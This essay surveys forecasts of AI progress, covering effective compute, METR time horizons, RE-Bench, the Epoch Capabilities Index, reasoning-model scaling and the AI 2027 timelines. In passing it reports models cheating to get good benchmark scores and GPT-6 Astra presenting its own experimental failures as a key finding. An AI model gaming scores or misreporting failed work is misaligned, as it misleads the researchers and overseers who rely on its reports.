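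The doubts may not matter much for simple extrapolation. If physical compute keeps growing as it has, the combined growth rate is the same whether a forecaster credits a gain to algorithms or to scale.

Whether algorithmic progress is independent of physical compute matters if compute growth slows. If physical compute growth fell from 3.6x to 1.5x a year and algorithms independently contributed 3x, effective compute would still grow 4.5x a year. If that 3x had instead come entirely from scale, in a fixed relationship with physical compute, algorithms would now add only 1.4x and effective compute would grow 2.1x a year. Reaching any higher level of effective compute would then take twice as long. The actual growth rate would probably fall between these two.

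Whether algorithmic gains depend on training scale matters just as much for models in which AI researchers improve algorithms quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly. In principle, a developer could reach 1e36 FLOP of effective compute with 1e31 FLOP of physical compute and a 100,000x gain from algorithms, or with 1e29 FLOP and a gain of ten million. If the larger gain appears only in larger training runs, the second option may be impossible, however good the researchers are.

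## Agent benchmarks and the length of tasks AI can complete

By 2025 forecasters had evidence that Cotra lacked in 2020. AI agents, language models that can use a computer and work through many steps unaided, could do some of an engineer's tasks but not others. Researchers could therefore measure how close AI was to automating the work and check the trend with each new model. Forecasters could not check estimates based on comparisons with the brain until training runs became large enough to rule one out.

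METR ranks tasks by how long they take people, since a score of 80 percent on an ordinary coding benchmark doesn't show what work a model could take over. The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the tasks as unrealistic.

METR's measure tracks what models can do at each release date, so forecasters need further assumptions to work out how much compute full automation would take.

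### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50 percent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the model would succeed on half its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks that come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to finish as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow person affects a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has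 no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got a good score by cheating, and rescore them. The last step is to fit a curve to the model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the probability of success is 50 percent.

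If h is ten hours and β is 0.6, the model has an 88 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35 percent chance of completing a twenty-hour task. Its chance is 80 percent at two hours, which is called its 80 percent horizon. METR publishes the 50 and 80 percent horizons but nothing as high as 99 percent, which would take many more very short tasks to measure accurately.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A task as long as the horizon can have much better or worse than even odds of success. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

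### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. Steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a definite date.

Most of those tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones. Its Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), released in January, removed some flawed tasks, added longer ones and raised the total from 170 to 228. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. The horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 when measured on the original suite, and every 131 days on the revised one.

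The doubling time fell by a fifth between those two calculations because METR had changed the tasks, not because the models had improved. The estimate for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose by half an hour, then fell back to about 4.9 hours after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March.

The choice of tasks doesn't explain all of the steepening. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began rising faster in 2024, around the time companies released the first reasoning models.

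On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached up to 27 hours.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Longest 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, trend since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3x | about 1 hour |
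| January 2026, old tasks, trend since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6x | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| January 2026, new tasks, trend since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10x | 27 hours |

The first and last rows are slightly inconsistent. A task length of one hour in March 2025, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached 47 hours by November 2026. Growth from one hour to 27 over that period implies a doubling time of 4.2 months. Both of METR's figures could still be right, because the one hour and the 27 hours come from different tasks.

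The same difficulty affects forecasts of the horizon. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called her prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure is far closer to her January prediction than to her later guess. But that guess was for tasks like those in the old suite, and the new tasks are harder, so it may have been less wrong than it appears.

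### RE-Bench

Of the tests in METR's original suite, RE-Bench is the closest to AI research, and it supplies some of the longest tasks. Wijk, Lin and colleagues released it in November 2024 with a paper also called *RE-Bench*. It has seven problems in machine learning engineering. In one, the contestant speeds up a program that runs on AI chips. In another, the contestant runs small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. A starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, but contestants can score above 1.

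Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82 percent of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24 percent. Wijk and colleagues then compared people and AI agents given equal total time, letting both divide it among several attempts and keep the best result.

The best agents of 2024 could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained much less from extra time. With two hours per problem, the agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

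Two years ago, experts still led models on long attempts at RE-Bench. Kinniment and colleagues have since found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. RE-Bench consists largely of optimisation problems, so the experts have probably lost their lead.

The RE-Bench results are good evidence that AI can do much of the engineering in AI research. They are weaker evidence about research taste, because someone else has already chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer, and contestants find out within hours whether an idea worked. RE-Bench has no task that requires choosing which of several ideas deserves a month of scarce experiment compute, as a researcher at an AI company may have to do.

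### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Cotra notes that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

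The human times are also least certain for long tasks, which are expensive to test on people. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. If the human times were all too high or too low by about as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. METR's averages also leave out people who failed, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

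If every human completion time is off by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change, but an error that grows with task length would change it. For example, METR may have assigned more skilled people to harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

METR's chart also treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models progressed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so METR's chart understates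 their later gains relative to those from that period.

Cotra wonders whether time horizon still makes sense as a measure for work that takes several weeks, because a team can divide a month-long project into parts, whereas one person has to debug a program from start to finish. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months, but AI might still be able to automate years-long research without a time horizon of years.

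### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's horizon covers a narrow set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers many more benchmarks, but its unit, unlike METR's, has no direct meaning. It uses Ho and colleagues' method of estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025).

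On any one benchmark, each additional point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. A rise from 50 to 73 percent correct therefore represents the same gain in points as a rise from 73 to 88 percent.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equals about four months of progress. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied the record within a week.

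An overall score can hide differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. The GPT-6 Astra score is three points lower than the newsletter's figure; scores can change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The software engineering scores matter more for forecasting automated coding, and they reverse the overall ranking.

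The index's points measure success on benchmarks, not the ability to do a job, so no score corresponds to automated AI research. Forecasters who use the index have to decide for themselves which score to treat as that milestone.

### Work without a checkable answer

Automatic scoring can count work as a success when an employer would reject it. METR asked maintainers of open-source software to review code by AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

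METR's tasks also differ from a job because a new employee or contractor could do them without knowing the project, whereas experienced staff rely on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. METR thinks its human times are probably too long for this reason, since professionals do equivalent work faster in their own jobs. Work equivalent to a two-hour task in the suite may take an experienced engineer much less than two hours.

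The November report added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Those descriptions are hard to reconcile, but models had improved either way, because METR had rated them clearly below the bar a year earlier. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this kind to give a doubling time for them yet.

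Epoch AI tested the judgement of six models on its own work and published the results on 17 November, three days before METR's report. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the models, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard for Epoch AI's staff on any task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the method and an earlier round of results. The models attempted tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Graders marked the output against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100 percent means Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

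In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent on real work. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65 percent, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, even though the two November models had nearly the same ECI score.

Some of the mistakes would be serious in automated research. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong found that models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they could not be trusted to check their own research.

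Epoch AI grades strictly, so an output that meets most of the requirements still fails. The test also leaves out work that AI has already taken over, such as a basic chart-making task that Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The models' failure on every remaining task is therefore weaker evidence of their limits than it seems, and Fable's rise of 17 points in a few weeks suggests that models may soon pass some of those tasks.

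The two reports are compatible because they apply different tests. METR's 27 hours is the length of task that a model completes half the time when a program can score the work, while Epoch AI's test is whether Epoch AI could use the output without repairs. Both found that models do worse when success depends on judgement. The Automated Coder milestone depends mostly on the skills that METR measures best, but the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone also requires judgement, so a doubling of the time horizon does not justify moving both dates by the same amount.

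OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Faisal describes how the investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap with data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated the 80 percent horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart. These figures are rough, and the one for OpenAI includes an adjustment. If they are right and the gap stays constant, horizons on real work are about five doublings behind those on METR's tasks, or a year and a half at the current pace. If the gap is growing, horizons on real work are doubling more slowly than those on METR's tasks, and the delay will lengthen.

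## Reasoning models and the meaning of training compute

Both METR's time horizon and the ECI began rising faster around the time OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. o1 was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and science. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI probably built it from GPT-4o using less than 20 percent more training compute. Anyone who judged models by the size of their training runs would have expected o1 to perform almost the same as GPT-4o.

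GPT-5 was a bigger surprise because it probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern.

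Reasoning models affect forecasts in three ways. They get more capability from the same pretrained model, which lowers the compute requirement. They also use more compute while answering, which estimates of training compute alone leave out. Finally, they gave developers a new kind of training to scale up from almost nothing, which temporarily speeds up growth but doesn't change how much compute a milestone requires.

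### How reasoning models learn

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text. To make a reasoning model, developers add a long stage of reinforcement learning (RL). The model receives a hard problem, usually in mathematics or coding, and writes out a chain of thought before answering. A program checks the answer, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful chains of thought more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns habits such as checking its work and trying another approach when it gets stuck.

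OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1 or o3, the successor it announced in December 2024. The best public figures are for R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and which scored about as well as o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6e23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million, about a fifth of what DeepSeek spent on pretraining.

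Nvidia used about 1e23 FLOP on reinforcement learning for a comparable model, and Microsoft used less than 1e20 for its much smaller Phi-4-reasoning. But both companies had first trained their models on answers from existing reasoning models, so these figures leave out most of the compute needed to develop that reasoning ability in the first place.

R1 also provides a partial test of Cotra's effective horizon length. Epoch AI assumes that Phi-4-reasoning wrote about 10,000 tokens per answer. A person would need more than half an hour to read that much, so an answer treated as one data point falls in Cotra's medium horizon band. For a model of R1's size, Cotra's formula requires at least hundreds of billions of data points. R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, which is only 200 million answers of that length.

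The R1 result supports the assumption behind Cotra's GPT-N anchor, that a pretrained model needs far less data for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. However, the result covers only skills with checkable answers. Cotra had proposed long horizons mainly for models that must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and R1 provides no evidence about such models.

### More capability from the same pretrained model

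Epoch AI estimated how much extra pretraining would have improved a model as much as reasoning did. It fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of GPT models to their benchmark scores, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x.

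A tenfold gain from reasoning lowers a requirement measured in late-2024 FLOP by one order of magnitude, or about a year of growth at 10.7x. It does not change a requirement measured in 2020 FLOP, because it counts as algorithmic progress since 2020. Epoch AI's later estimate of 10x a year for algorithmic progress is already meant to include the gain from reasoning, so forecasters who use that estimate should not add the gain again.

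The gain varies a lot between tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, including one in which models work out where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing. The largest gains came in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Reasoning has therefore probably reduced the compute needed for an Automated Coder by more than the compute needed for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also needs research taste.

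It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from training. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to thinking for longer. Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used the same data to argue that longer thinking accounts for most of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output supports Ord's argument to some extent. Even without extended thinking, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the half that Epoch AI attributed to training includes some gain from longer answers.

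### Compute spent while answering

In Ord's example, reinforcement learning let the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. The company pays for those extra tokens every time someone uses the model, and the training total doesn't include that compute.

Ord cites two earlier studies suggesting that using 1,000 times more compute to answer a question improves results about as much as using 100 times more compute in training. At that rate, thinking for 30 times as long is equivalent to about 10 times more training compute, which would explain all of Epoch AI's central estimate. This favours Ord's reading only weakly, because Epoch AI's range is so wide.

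The training compute required therefore depends on how much compute the developer is willing to use on each task. Suppose that automating AI research takes a training run of 1e32 FLOP if the AI answers briefly. At the same exchange rate, 1e30 FLOP would be enough if the AI used 1,000 times as much compute on each task. A forecaster who published only the 1e30 figure would seem to have found the problem 100 times easier, even though much of the compute had moved from training to use.

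In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson estimated that running AI for longer could bring AGI about five years sooner. He reasoned that if nobody can train AGI by about 2035, developers will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of their best models. They could use the spare capacity to make weaker models more capable, through chain of thought or by generating many answers and picking the best.

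Davidson was right about the technique, but companies adopted it about ten years before the surplus he described. Forecasters who extrapolate from the models of 2025 and 2026 should not subtract another five years, because those models already use long reasoning.

The cost could limit how far this goes. In April, Ord (2025) noted that the estimated cost of running an early version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, had risen from $20 to $200 per task, even at the cheaper setting. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by very roughly 5x to 10x a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and although each token cost more, the total cost fell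 by a factor of three.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models also use more compute because they now do larger tasks. If a task would take a person ten times as long, an AI can spend ten times as much on it and still cost the same fraction of the person's wages. Cost becomes a problem for companies only when that fraction rises. According to the post, it probably mostly did not rise in 2025, but the graphs illustrating the point use made-up data.

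These replies show that high costs at launch need not last. But the problem remains for forecasts of when AI research is first automated, because the first system able to do it would run at the launch price. It would also compete with experiments for the company's chips.

### Scaling up from a small base

Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. They could therefore increase the compute for later stages many times over without greatly raising the total. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier.

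Suppose a developer starts with reinforcement learning at 1 percent of its training budget and multiplies it by ten every four months. The whole budget, measured in FLOP, grows 4x a year. Setting the initial budget to 1 gives:

| Month | Whole training budget | Reinforcement learning | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 6% |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 12 | 4 | 10 | impossible |

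Reinforcement learning takes up half the budget after eight and a half months and would take up all of it after ten. It can then grow only as fast as the budget, so its growth slows from 1,000x a year, or tenfold every four months, to 4x a year. It would reach half the budget in six months if it grew tenfold every three months, and in eleven if it grew tenfold every five. If it started from R1's share of about 17 percent and grew at the original pace, it would reach half in less than three months.

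xAI seems to have reached this point first. A chart in the launch video for Grok 4, released in July 2025, suggested that reinforcement learning had used as much compute as pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

Even growth of 4x a year may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. One company can increase its training compute faster than that by buying a larger share of the chips or using more of its own for training, but the industry as a whole cannot do so for long.

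Comparisons of this kind also depend on whether one measures compute in chip time or in FLOP. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. Reinforcement learning might therefore perform only half as many FLOP as pretraining in the same chip time.

Training compute usually refers to the final training run and excludes experiments, so a smaller final run does not necessarily mean that a company needs less compute to make progress. OpenAI may have used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimates that its spending on research compute, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

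### How much reinforcement learning buys

Ord argues that improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a very large amount of compute. He relies on OpenAI's charts of its models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting o1 use 100 times more compute to answer raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this estimate, as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute raised the score from 26 to 88 percent.

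Ord then combines this with the exchange rate between compute used for answering and compute used for training. He concludes that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.

Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute while the starting amount was tiny. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before further gains required large increases in total compute.

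Epoch AI agrees that spending more compute on answers is often the better use of it, at least for tasks a model can already do that way. But it objects that Ord's estimate relies on slopes read from a few points, and that better methods can change the slope. It cites an experiment in which one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another, though at a much smaller scale than o1's training. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost.

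Systematic evidence on how the results of reinforcement learning depend on compute is recent. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this and fitted S-shaped curves to the results. Such a curve is steepest in the middle, so no single exchange rate holds along its whole length. Ord's figure could be too optimistic near the top of the curve, even if it is right for o1 and o3.

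The exchange rate determines how large a temporary boost the scale-up could give. In the worked example, the share of reinforcement learning rises by a factor of 50 while pretraining loses about half its budget. Ord estimates that 50 times more reinforcement learning is worth 3.7 times more pretraining, which makes the net gain about 1.8x. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 suggests a much higher rate, with tripling the compute used after pretraining at least as useful as tripling pretraining. If that held for the full 50-fold increase, the net gain would be at least 25x. With effective compute growing 10.7x a year, gains of 1.8x and 25x are worth about three months and 16 months of progress, respectively.

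Progress would not end when either ran out. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* points out that algorithmic progress of 3x a year and hardware improvements of 1.4x a year would still raise effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years, even if spending grew no faster than the economy.

### Forecasts after o3 and GPT-5

In early 2025, R1's low cost seemed a reason to expect fast progress. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* argued that results should improve greatly once companies spent a few orders of magnitude more on reinforcement learning. It noted that this was part of why Epoch researcher Ege Erdil predicted an acceleration in 2025.

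Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Its author had thought that models might reach eight hours by August of that year. He lowered his probability that AI would be capable of fully automating AI R&D by the start of 2029 from 25 percent at the beginning of 2025 to about 15 percent, and his probability for the start of 2033 from 50 to about 45 percent.

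He noted that the horizon had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. He added that o3 might have caused a one-time jump, with progress since then closer to the old rate. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. These revisions concern the speed of progress and don't imply that he thought AI research had become harder to automate.

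*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, developed the idea of a one-time boost. By then the horizon was doubling about every three and a half months. The essay's best guess was that progress would slow to the old rate of one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, or roughly two years ahead of it.

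One reader of the essay saw signs that the slowdown had already begun. The 80 percent time horizon had risen quickly up to o3, then seemed to return to its earlier slope. The 50 percent horizon did not show the same pattern, and the author wanted more data before deciding.

### Did progress slow in 2026?

METR's data through November 2026 show no such slowdown. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, almost the same as the essay's figure. As a rough check, if horizons had grown steadily from GPT-5's in August 2025, they would have reached about 11 hours by 20 November 2026 with a doubling time of 210 days, about 16 hours with 170 days, and about 26 hours with 135 days. METR measured up to 27 hours, though on a new and harder set of tasks.

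The best ECI score also rose faster than before. It went from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 14.

An Epoch AI analysis from April 2026 found that capabilities jumped once when reasoning models arrived, and that reasoning models then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Three of four capability measures showed this pattern. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. At the time, the faster improvement could still have been a temporary effect of scaling up reinforcement learning. The gains since then make it less likely that this is the full explanation.

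METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3x to 3x and that the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. That period includes the first year of reasoning models, so progress was faster than during their early scale-up.

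One possible explanation is that something else took over as the boost faded. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports METR's judgement that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that this contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Dividing the overall speedup by 1.7 leaves progress at about 1.2 times its earlier speed, so on these figures it would not have slowed even without AI's help. METR's estimate has too wide a range for confidence in that conclusion, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

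Larger models may have helped too. Epoch AI had predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would return to bigger training runs after GPT-5, and SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times larger. A one-off increase in size would bring some future progress forward, much like a one-off increase in reinforcement learning.

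Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their training compute now goes to reinforcement learning. The prediction that growth in reinforcement learning compute would have to slow may well have been correct, since it follows from simple arithmetic. The mistake was to expect overall progress to slow with it by the end of 2026. The essay's forecast runs through 2027, and the supply of chips still limits how fast training can grow, but a forecaster who assumed a return to seven-month doublings this year would have underestimated November's models.

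## Forecasts built on benchmark trends

METR's trend shows how quickly AI is improving at coding tasks. To predict from it when coding will be automated, a forecaster has to decide how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and whether the trend will hold until then. The AI 2027 group published a forecast of this kind in April 2025 and has revised it several times since. The first version extrapolated over time and did not state how much compute the milestone would take, but the December 2025 version calculates this.

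### The two methods of AI 2027

Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch wrote the timelines forecast for AI 2027. They estimated when the leading AI company would have a Superhuman Coder, using two methods and a range of values for each uncertain input.

The first method, time horizon extension, starts from the 80 percent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had put at 15 minutes. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten years, with an 80 percent interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was six weeks. These are working times, so a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he raised the figure for METR's tasks because they are tidier and because METR timed people who didn't know the code.

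Both forecasters used a doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's long-run figure of seven months and its figure of 3.5 months for the period since 2024. They gave a probability of 45 to 50 percent to steady doubling, 40 to 45 percent to superexponential growth (each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last), and 10 percent to a slowdown.

Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings, which would take 73 months at a steady doubling rate or 37 months on the superexponential curve. Getting to six weeks would take 45 months at the steady rate or 29 months on the superexponential curve. The higher threshold is 83 times the lower one, and using it delays the forecast date by more than two years at the steady rate but by eight months on the superexponential curve.

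The forecasters then added about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have new models before the public does. Finally, they allowed for AI speeding up research before the SC arrived. Lifland's median estimate was that an SC would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. The forecasters attributed half of all progress to growth in compute, which AI would not speed up, so overall progress would be 4.75 times as fast when the SC arrived.

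The second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning engineering problems. The forecasters estimated when AI would score 1.5 on five of the problems, which is about the score they expected the best human to reach in eight hours. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

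| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the central estimates | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

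Lifland trusted this method more because it deals with the gaps directly instead of accounting for them with one very long horizon. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that such lists of gaps have a poor record, since people tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. One reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal. But the row for anything else is a guess about gaps not yet discovered, and FutureSearch's guess is almost five times Jurkovic's.

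The gap for vague goals and missing tests looks real so far, because models in November 2026 still did worse at work that needs judgement than at work a program can score.

### Results and the compute forecast

The table gives each forecaster's median year for an SC, with the 80 percent interval in brackets.

| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
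| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The overall estimates are later than the models' because they allow for factors the models leave out. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch added about a year because governments might intervene, and leading companies might suffer setbacks or might not make a superhuman coder their first priority.

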